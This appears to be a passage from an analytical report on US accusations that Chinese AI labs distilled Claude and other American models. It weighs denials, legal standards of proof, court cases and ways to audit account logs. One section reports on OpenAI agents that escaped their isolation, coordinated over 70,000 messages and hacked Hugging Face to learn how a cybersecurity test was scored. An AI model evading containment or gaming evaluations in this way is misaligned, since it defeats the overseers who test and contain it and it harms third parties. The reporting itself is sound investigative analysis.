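The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American charge against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". In April, a day after the White House memorandum on distillation, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks" on China's AI industry, as quoted by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson did not mention an inquiry, and one day is very little time to investigate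 a whole industry's training data. Diplomats would probably deny such a charge whether or not it was true, so their denial mostly shows that Beijing will defend the companies.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) later made an argument that outsiders can check. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a statement of July 27, it said that Chinese and American models had come out too close together for the charge to be plausible. The timing gives this argument some support in the case of Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable. Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations* reports that a US order of June 12 made Anthropic limit access to Fable and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so it had little time to collect Fable's answers and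 train on them. But the argument does not cover older Claude models, which Moonshot could have been querying for months.

A company's own denial can be more informative because the company has the records. Business Standard reported that Alibaba says it does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary models. This addresses the claim that it trained on such outputs, but not the claim that people linked to Alibaba opened thousands of fraudulent accounts.

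A laboratory can also buy Claude's answers and train on them without opening any accounts, so it could truthfully deny having fraudulent ones. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that record their customers' requests and sell the logs as training data. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had bought Claude transcripts from outside vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

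Readers also need to check which accusation a denial answers. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) includes a statement from Alibaba that an allegation had no basis in fact or law, but Alibaba was responding to the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, not to Anthropic's accusation.

Huawei gave a more specific denial in a dispute between two Chinese companies. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro model had copied elements of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's research lab replied the next day that Pangu was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei had published the model's weights a few days earlier, so outsiders could compare them with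 Qwen's. The denial could still be false, but a false denial would have been riskier for Huawei than for the embassy.

### Silence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In June, Alibaba had no comment on the distillation charge, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By the next day, it had also not answered the Global Times, a newspaper likely to be sympathetic. Moonshot had issued no statement two days after the White House accused it in July, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

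A company that does not "immediately respond" may only have missed a reporter's deadline. If it stays silent for days, it has probably decided to. A guilty company has reason to stay silent because Anthropic could use its unpublished logs to disprove a detailed denial. But managers at an innocent company may not know whether an employee bought access through a reseller, and their lawyers might want to find out before anyone makes a statement investors could rely on.

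Alibaba also had a reason to speak, because Anthropic's accusation sent the company's shares down sharply, according to Outlook Business. In the disclosure models of the early 1980s, investors can treat silence as bad news because a company with good news can prove it. An accused developer can't easily prove that Claude's answers are missing from trillions of tokens of training data, so its silence reveals much less than it would in those models. Silence also does a Chinese company less harm when the Commerce Ministry answers on its behalf, because reporters cannot usefully question the ministry about the company's training records.

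### The reply that everyone distills

On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry answered the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones, and said that describing it as an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

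Elon Musk had given the best-known support for this reply on April 30, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that he admitted to OpenAI's lawyers that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*, he first called distillation a general practice among AI companies, then said xAI had "partly" done it.

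Musk's admission about xAI is credible because he made it under oath and it could help OpenAI, his opponent in the case. His claim about the rest of the industry is weaker evidence because it made xAI's behavior look ordinary and he may not know what other companies do. He also testified that it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." Validation can mean comparing a model's answers with a rival's, which does not require training on them.

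The reply that distillation is "normal practice" does not address whether a company used fraudulent accounts to do it. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, The Free Press Journal reports. The Commerce Ministry did not mention fraudulent accounts in its July statement, and Chen and Li report no answer on them in September, although this is the part of the charge for which Anthropic has the best records.

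A defender of the Chinese companies could reply that they have no honest way to buy access because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. An American rival can at least open an account in its own name. This explains why a Chinese developer might use false identities, but it does not make those identities genuine or show that Anthropic consented. The ministry's reply is more persuasive as an objection to the word "theft" and to any penalty for distillation that would apply regardless of how a company obtained the outputs.

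CSET, which translated the July statement, noted that the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The ministry's wording was slightly narrower. It said there was no actual evidence that Chinese companies relied on distillation, which doesn't rule out that some of them used it. Denying the accusation and calling the practice widespread are logically compatible, but if distillation is as common as the ministry claims, it is more likely that at least some of the accused companies did it.

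### Accusing the accusers

In the same July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce said that many American AI developers had themselves distilled Chinese models in their research. It prefaced the claim only with "As we understand it", named no company or model, and gave no evidence. Michael Kratsios of the White House had also published no evidence against Moonshot, but he had named the company, the model it allegedly distilled and the model it allegedly trained. Moonshot could therefore have answered him directly, whereas no American company could tell whether the ministry was accusing it.

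The ministry's general claim is still probably true. Interconnects had already reported that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models were largely distilled from Chinese ones. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly permits distillation, so an American company that distilled R1 had permission and didn't need false accounts. To show a double standard, the ministry would need evidence that an American company took a closed Chinese model's outputs by deception and that officials in Washington did not object. Musk's admission comes closer, because OpenAI's terms forbid such training, but it concerns two American companies.

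News coverage overstated the counter-accusation. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* reported that Beijing had accused Washington of distilling Chinese models, but the ministry had accused American companies, not the US government.

Another piece of supposed evidence was a reported glitch in June 2026 in which Claude called itself Qwen. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* describes how the episode became a joke that the copying might have gone both ways. The glitch deserves as little weight as a Chinese model calling itself Claude, since a model could learn either name from ordinary web pages.

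In the Global Times, Chen and Zhang pointed to Anthropic's own conduct, citing its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Universal Music Publishing Group and two other publishers are still suing Anthropic over the use of song lyrics to train Claude, in two cases that include a claim for more than $3 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that Anthropic is contesting the suits on fair use grounds. Courts can test these complaints because they name a company and describe specific works, but the complaints have no bearing on who opened the accounts.

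Chen and Zhang also quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation less than three months later. He may be right, but his former role at SenseTime gave him an interest in defending Chinese companies.

One counter-accusation proved largely correct. According to Outlook Business, a Reddit user claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checked whether its user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory and passed this on through hidden changes to the model's instructions. Other users could check the claim because it named a product and described a mechanism to look for. On July 1, an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, confirmed that the company had begun the experiment in March to stop unauthorized resellers and protect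 against distillation, and said it was being removed. Some users called it "spyware", but that label remains disputed.

Alibaba then classified Claude Code as high-risk software, banned employees from using it from July 10, and told them to switch to its own tool. This suggests that some employees had been using Claude Code even though Anthropic does not offer it in China. They might have wanted it just to write software, so their apparent access is very weak evidence of distillation.

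With its September reply, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. The threat gives American officials another reason to accuse without imposing penalties. It is weak evidence of whether the companies distilled anything, because Beijing would want to protect them from sanctions either way.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

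DeepSeek answered the earliest accusation in more detail. In January 2025, OpenAI claimed that R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT. That September, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, after review by eight experts. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model, V3-Base, included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said that DeepSeek had not added them intentionally.

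This denial was riskier than a remark to a reporter, since a false statement could lead Nature to retract the paper. The acknowledgment also makes the denial more believable. It leaves open the possibility that R1 inherited some of ChatGPT's behavior through the web, which is different from deliberate distillation.

The reviewers could check whether DeepSeek's method could plausibly explain its results. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its training scores came mainly from software that checked its final answers to mathematics and programming problems. Other laboratories then improved models with similar methods. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, told Nature's news staff that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but that these replications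 suggested DeepSeek had probably not needed them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as any published rebuttal could be.

The replications are weaker evidence about what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs even if it did not need them, and many of the replications started from Qwen models, whose training data may have included other models' answers. The reviewers could not search DeepSeek's data for OpenAI's outputs because DeepSeek had not released it. A paper on training methods also could not settle whether DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions, as OpenAI later alleged.

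The denial is also limited to the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025, and most of the models on the American agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after that. DeepSeek could have described the original R1 honestly and still have distilled American models for later versions.

### Why an innocent company may refuse to open its records

An accused company could let outsiders inspect its training data and logs, but it might have good reasons to refuse even if it had never distilled a rival's model. How a developer chooses and filters its data is among its most valuable trade secrets, and the inspectors might come from a competitor or a foreign government. The data might also contain pirated books or song lyrics. Anthropic's settlement and the suits against it show how expensive that can be, and Chinese developers could face similar claims.

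Training logs can show which chips a company used and where. Kratsios accused Moonshot of both obtaining restricted Nvidia servers and distilling Fable. If only the chip charge were true, opening its logs could clear Moonshot of distillation but incriminate it over the hardware. Chinese law also makes disclosure harder by requiring companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies.

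A company's refusal to allow a full inspection is only weak evidence of guilt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company did or did not distill, and expects 95 percent of guilty companies and 85 percent of innocent ones to refuse. A refusal should then raise the reader's estimate of guilt only from 50 to about 53 percent. Agreement should lower the estimate to 25 percent, even before anyone looks at the records.

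A narrower request would make a refusal more informative. Anthropic could give an independent examiner the answers it had sent to suspicious accounts, and the examiner could search the accused company's training data for them without showing that data to Anthropic or the US government. An innocent company would have less reason to refuse such a search. If only 30 percent of innocent companies refused, compared with 90 percent of guilty ones, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 50 to 75 percent. If the search found nothing, the strength of that evidence would still depend on whether the company had handed over all of its data.

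## What courts, agencies and independent investigators require as proof

A Chinese developer can refuse to show its training records to a rival, a reporter or a foreign government. Refusing a court is harder, because a judge can order both sides to produce documents and penalize either for withholding them. But American developers have taken their complaints about distillation mostly to the press, Congress and federal agencies, which require much less proof.

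### Standards of proof

A company that accuses a rival in a press statement doesn't have to prove anything first. Its main legal risk is a defamation suit. In an American court, an accused company such as Moonshot or Alibaba would have to show that the accusation was false. If the judge treated the company as a public figure, it would also have to show that the accuser knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The suit would let the accuser's lawyers demand training records, which even an innocent company may want to keep private.

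The Commerce Department needs more than that to put a company on the Entity List. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) describes the test as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organization has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The facts need not show that the organization has done anything wrong yet. A committee from several departments decides by majority vote and doesn't have to hear the organization first, though the organization can ask for removal afterward.

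Courts seldom review these decisions, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual kind of challenge. In 2021, however, a federal judge reviewed a Pentagon listing and blocked the department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge found the Pentagon's evidence insufficient. It consisted largely of Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry.

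In a civil suit, the plaintiff has to prove that each part of its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Prosecutors in a criminal trial have to prove every part of the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

| Forum | What the accuser must show | Who decides | Can the accused answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Nothing in advance | Readers | Only if the accuser or a reporter asks |
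| Entity List | Reasonable cause, from specific facts, to believe there is a threat to US interests | A committee of federal officials | Not as a right |
| Civil suit | Each part of the claim is more likely true than not | A judge or jury | Yes |
| Criminal trial | Each part of the charge beyond reasonable doubt | A jury, or a judge alone | Yes |

The thresholds differ because mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose that punishing an innocent company is k times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Baliga and colleagues' rule for when to punish then requires a probability of guilt of at least

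k / (k + 1)

A civil court treats the two mistakes as about equally bad, so k is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio would put k at 10 and the threshold at 91 percent, although judges generally decline to give reasonable doubt a number. Officials who think a missed threat is three times as bad as a mistaken listing would use a threshold of 25 percent.

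A civil verdict for the plaintiff doesn't always mean that the whole claim is likely to be true. Suppose the plaintiff must prove access, use and who was responsible, and a jury thinks each is 70 percent likely. If the three were independent, the chance that all are true would be only 34 percent, yet the plaintiff could win. In practice, the three usually support one another, so the combined chance is higher.

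### Why an accuser may stay out of court

A developer whose evidence would satisfy the Commerce Department but not a jury has a reason to lobby for a listing instead of suing. A developer with excellent evidence may also prefer a listing, because it can come sooner and a lawsuit would expose the developer's own records.

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. If Anthropic sued Moonshot, it would probably have to hand over account logs and explain how it had distinguished Moonshot's traffic from other customers'. Moonshot's lawyers would ask how often that method had misidentified a customer, how much money Anthropic had lost, and whether Anthropic had ever trained on another company's outputs. A judge can restrict sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts, which would keep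 Anthropic's methods from Moonshot's engineers, but embarrassing facts could still come out at a public trial.

Musk's admission about xAI illustrates the risk of suing. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* points out that he made it under cross-examination in a lawsuit he had brought himself. A developer that has never sued over distillation may therefore have weak evidence, secrets of its own, or a cheaper way than litigation to get what it wants.

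### What the Micron case proved

A civil court, the US officials who manage the Entity List and the criminal courts reached different results in the dispute over the memory-chip secrets of Micron, an American manufacturer. In 2016, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop memory technology with Fujian Jinhua, a new, state-backed Chinese company. UMC had recruited people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and American prosecutors later alleged that one of them had copied more than 900 confidential files before he left. Yicai's *JHICC welcomes the verdict of being unguilty* reports that Micron sued both companies in December 2017.

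The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, citing "a significant risk" that the company would become involved in activities contrary to national security, as quoted by the Global Times. The department worried that Jinhua's new factory, probably using American technology, would undercut American suppliers of chips for military systems. It didn't have to find that Jinhua had stolen anything. Days later, the Justice Department announced an indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three individuals for conspiring to steal Micron's secrets. American equipment makers stopped serving the factory and UMC suspended its work on the project, so Jinhua suffered the main penalty years before its trial.

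In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. It paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, and prosecutors dropped more serious charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Micron settled its civil dispute with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in December 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges* quotes Micron calling the Jinhua agreement a "global settlement" that ended all litigation between the companies. They did not publish the terms, so the settlement does not show whether Jinhua took anything.

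On February 27, 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a non-jury trial, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove the company misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| UMC committed trade-secret theft | UMC admitted it in a guilty plea |
| Jinhua committed trade-secret theft or economic espionage | The judge acquitted it |
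| Jinhua owed Micron damages | The companies settled before a court decided |
| Jinhua posed a risk to national security | The Commerce Department found reasonable cause to believe so |

These results are compatible. UMC could have obtained and used Micron's secrets without Jinhua receiving them, or Jinhua could have received them without knowing where they came from. Jinhua may also have known without the evidence being strong enough to convict it. A judge who thinks a defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty should still acquit. UMC's plea is strong evidence against UMC, because it accepted a large fine and a criminal record, but weaker evidence against Jinhua, because UMC could reduce its penalty by helping the prosecutors.

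An acquittal should still make a reader somewhat less sure of guilt. Suppose a reader was 80 percent sure that Jinhua was guilty and expected courts to acquit 30 percent of guilty defendants and 90 percent of innocent ones. With these invented figures, the acquittal would lower the estimate to 57 percent. Jinhua's acquittal did not by itself take the company off the Entity List, because the listing had never depended on proof of theft.

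### Google's files and Linwei Ding

Prosecutors had unusually good evidence of what Linwei Ding took from Google because he had copied it to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that he uploaded files from May 2022 to May 2023 and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. The jury saw evidence of more than 2,000 confidential pages. Ding's defense argued mainly that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

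In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

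The order, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the most suggestive evidence came later. In November 2023, Ding circulated a document proposing to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform to suit "China's national conditions", and late that year he applied to a government-backed talent program. He may not have had state support in mind when he copied the files, and the gap in time may help explain the ruling.

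The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. His August ruling called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, when he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". He also said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime.

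On October 19, the US State Department then sanctioned five companies that no court had tried. They were Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up program MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (abbreviated as PAIPA in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026), which was enacted in January 2023. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets on or after January 5, 2023. Ding had made many of his uploads before that date.

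The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied investing and said the sanctions came without prior communication, The Straits Times reported. Bank and shareholder records could probably settle the dispute. In court, the government would have had to produce such evidence and let MiraclePlus respond before any penalty.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. For now, the criminal case establishes that an employee stole Google's secrets, but not that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or that any Chinese company used them to train a better model.

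### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information with them, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, and gave xAI a chance to revise it. She wrote that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). Instead, xAI had pointed to eight employees who moved to OpenAI at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported.

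At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a plausible claim. xAI's suit therefore failed before anyone weighed its evidence. The company asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but Lin replied that it should have investigated sufficiently before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

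Lin dismissed the revised complaint on June 15 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling did not decide whether individual employees took xAI's files, and xAI has separately sued one former engineer. The ruling shows that a company can't obtain a rival's records merely by proving that people or data left its own offices.

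Anthropic would probably do better than xAI at this stage because it alleges conduct by the accused companies themselves, which xAI did not. It says it traced accounts to named laboratories and watched some of them use Claude to run training systems. Anthropic would still have to prove these allegations later.

### Legal obstacles to suing over distillation

News coverage through late November 2026 contains no report of an American developer suing a Chinese one over distillation, although reporters could have missed a case. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, so a plaintiff who proved it happened would still need to show that the campaign broke some other rule. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and which contracts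 or statutes limited that access.

Breach of contract seems the simplest claim. Hulse, Newby and colleagues write in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that unauthorized distillation would likely breach the teacher model's terms of service. But the developer must connect the accused company to the person who accepted those terms. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, it would have to prove who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. If a laboratory bought transcripts from a reseller, only the reseller may have agreed to the terms. Harm is also hard to measure when the distiller paid for the answers. The developer would have to show that it lost sales to the student model because of the copying, which again raises the unanswered question of share.

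A court might also refuse to enforce the ban on training competitors, because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that amount to control over copying. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares AI terms with those of Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius sued Google for displaying lyrics copied from its site, and lost because it was using a contract to claim something like copyright in words it did not own. The paper predicts that bans on training competing models will face the same objection in most federal appeals circuits. A claim about false identities would be easier to separate from copyright, since lying to open an account is a different wrong from copying the model's output.

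Copyright gives a developer little protection. American law generally protects only works with a human author, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who requested it. Hulse and colleagues note that the student model may have a different architecture from the teacher, so it may not contain a copy of the teacher's design. OpenAI also defends its own training on other people's writing as fair use, and Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* notes that this complicates any argument that DeepSeek stole from it.

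Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret. An answer sold to a customer is not very secret, and the law permits a buyer to study a product and work out how it was made, but it does not permit deception. A 2020 appeals ruling may help developers. The court held that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. By analogy, obtaining millions of answers through false accounts might be misappropriation, even though obtaining one answer would not be. Developers would have a stronger case over reasoning they deliberately hide from customers, such as the material OpenAI says people linked to Moonshot tried to extract.

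Judgments against Chinese defendants are also hard to collect, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments and a laboratory with no American office or bank account has little that a US court could seize. Suing can still be worthwhile when a Chinese company has business to lose in America, and Alibaba has more to lose there than DeepSeek does. In 2020, a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions about $765 million against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had hired Motorola engineers and used Motorola's code. Courts later reduced the award. Hytera had a reason to fight the case because it sold radios in the United States.

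These obstacles make sanctions more attractive. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, court remedies often fall short when the beneficiaries of a theft are overseas. The government first used PAIPA in February 2026, but to use it against distillation, officials would still have to decide that the material taken was a trade secret. Chinese regulators could also act. Reuters reported that at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

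### Evidence that outsiders can check

An accuser can publish its evidence without going to court. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*, which attributed thefts from at least 141 organizations to a hacking group in Shanghai and argued that the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. Mandiant had recorded the hackers connecting 1,905 times to the computers they used for attacks. More than 97 percent of those connections came from Shanghai internet addresses and systems set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant also traced online aliases and released more than 3,000 technical indicators, including domain names and fingerprints of malicious files.

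Other defenders could test whether one group had carried out many of the attacks by searching their own networks for those indicators. The link to the military unit, which rested mainly on location, size and the unit's apparent mission, was harder to test. Some critics said Mandiant had not properly considered other groups in Shanghai, and China denied the charge. The Justice Department indicted five officers of the unit in May 2014, which supported Mandiant's conclusion, though no trial followed. Mandiant sold security services and gained a great deal of attention from the report, but readers could allow for that interest and still check the indicators.

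Anthropic's disclosures contain much less of this kind of material, partly because distillers can throw away an account more easily than hackers can rebuild a network of infected computers. As a result, outsiders have less to compare, and another developer can't search its logs for an account pattern that Anthropic describes only in general terms.

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND report, proposed a standing organization to investigate major cyberattacks. Technical experts from companies and universities would work with the victim's consent and publish their findings and methods. The report excluded governments from membership because a government that both investigates an attack and retaliates for it has an interest in the finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ many of the relevant experts on distillation but are also the accusers, so an independent body investigating it would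 also need to exclude them from cases about their own models and probably their rivals'. It would need members whom Chinese companies trusted, and without subpoena powers it would still depend on the parties for records.

The law professor Kristen Eichensehr, in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), preferred several independent sources of attribution to one central body. She argued that international law should require governments to support public accusations with enough evidence for others to cross-check. Several governments, including Britain's, have said they have no legal duty to disclose such evidence. By her standard, the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports its claims about the distillers' methods better than its claims about what DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on.

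### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has shown that an outsider can examine some of a developer's most sensitive records and publish useful findings. On August 26, 2026, it reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) says the messages were about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR took the narrower view that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

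METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so it must have seen records that OpenAI normally keeps private. It could confirm how the agents had coordinated and give counts that nobody could have derived from Hugging Face's servers alone. METR described the investigation as brief. An outside reviewer who relies on a company's records can analyze them, but will find it harder to establish that none are missing.

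Conditions were also easier than they would be in a distillation dispute. OpenAI had already admitted that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face had separate records of the same attack. If Anthropic invited METR to examine its case against Alibaba, METR would be working for the accuser and would see only Anthropic's records of an event that Alibaba disputes.

Courts may now test some of what is known about the intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in late September under California's computer-access law. In November, the state's attorney general also sued, alleging deficient safeguards and misleading statements, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit" and said the state had singled it out for a problem every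 major laboratory shares. If either case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can demand records that OpenAI might not have given a reviewer voluntarily.

### Inspecting account logs without publishing them

Anthropic could let a reviewer check its count of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba without releasing any customer's conversations. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said the fraudulent accounts shared one fixed prompt for extracting Claude's reasoning, and that this let it attribute all the activity to a single coordinated effort.

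A reviewer would first check that the logs were complete and unaltered. Anthropic could help by computing a hash of each day's logs (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and depositing it with an outside party at the time. A hash cannot show that the original entries were accurate, so the reviewer would also compare some of them with records from cloud providers and payment companies.

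The reviewer would then choose a random sample of the attributed exchanges, because Anthropic might pick the clearest examples. The reviewer would read them on Anthropic's premises, with names and personal details removed, and check whether each met a definition of distillation agreed in advance. If all the exchanges in a sample of 300 met the definition, the reviewer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total did not. If 30 of the 300 did not meet it, the best estimate would be that about 15 million of the 151 million were wrongly counted.

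The sample should also include heavy users whom Anthropic does not suspect, and the reviewer should not know which users are suspected. If the reviewer also classified many ordinary business customers as distillers, Anthropic's warning signs would be weaker evidence than they appear. The reviewer should also check how often the fixed prompt appears in unrelated accounts. Resellers and programmers share prompts, so it is strong evidence of a single operation only if it is rare among those accounts. Even then, it connects the suspected accounts only to one another, and the reviewer would need payment records or metadata to connect them to Alibaba.

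Courts already handle private logs in roughly this way. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, over the company's objection that this would invade users' privacy. A company would have to hand over less to an independent reviewer, who could read the sample on site and take away only the results.

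The review would be useful to others only if the reviewer were free to publish an unfavorable result and received the same fee either way. The published account could give the sample size, the error rates, the confidence in each attribution and the explanations the reviewer ruled out, while omitting the exact signals that would help a distiller avoid detection. The review could confirm that the access occurred and perhaps who was responsible. It could confirm that the accused trained on Claude's outputs only if the accused had left traces of its training work in Claude's logs, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

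## What outsiders can test in the models and the public record

Outsiders need a developer's permission to check its account logs, but they can query any model on sale or download an open-weight one. Researchers have used this access to run provenance tests on several of the disputed models. These tests help assess whether one model's outputs were used to train another, but they don't show whether those outputs came from fraudulent accounts, a reseller's logs, a public dataset or ordinary web pages.

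### When a model gives the wrong name

The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (December 2024) reported that DeepSeek V3 identified itself as ChatGPT and, when pressed, as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023. Such an answer doesn't prove theft, because a language model produces a likely continuation of the conversation rather than looking up its own history, and many web pages from those years show assistants introducing themselves as ChatGPT.

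Many models also sometimes misidentify themselves. For *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a researcher asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times each in eight languages. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers, though the median model did so less than 1 percent of the time. Claude called itself Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek in Russian. A single screenshot of a model giving a wrong name is therefore almost no evidence of theft.

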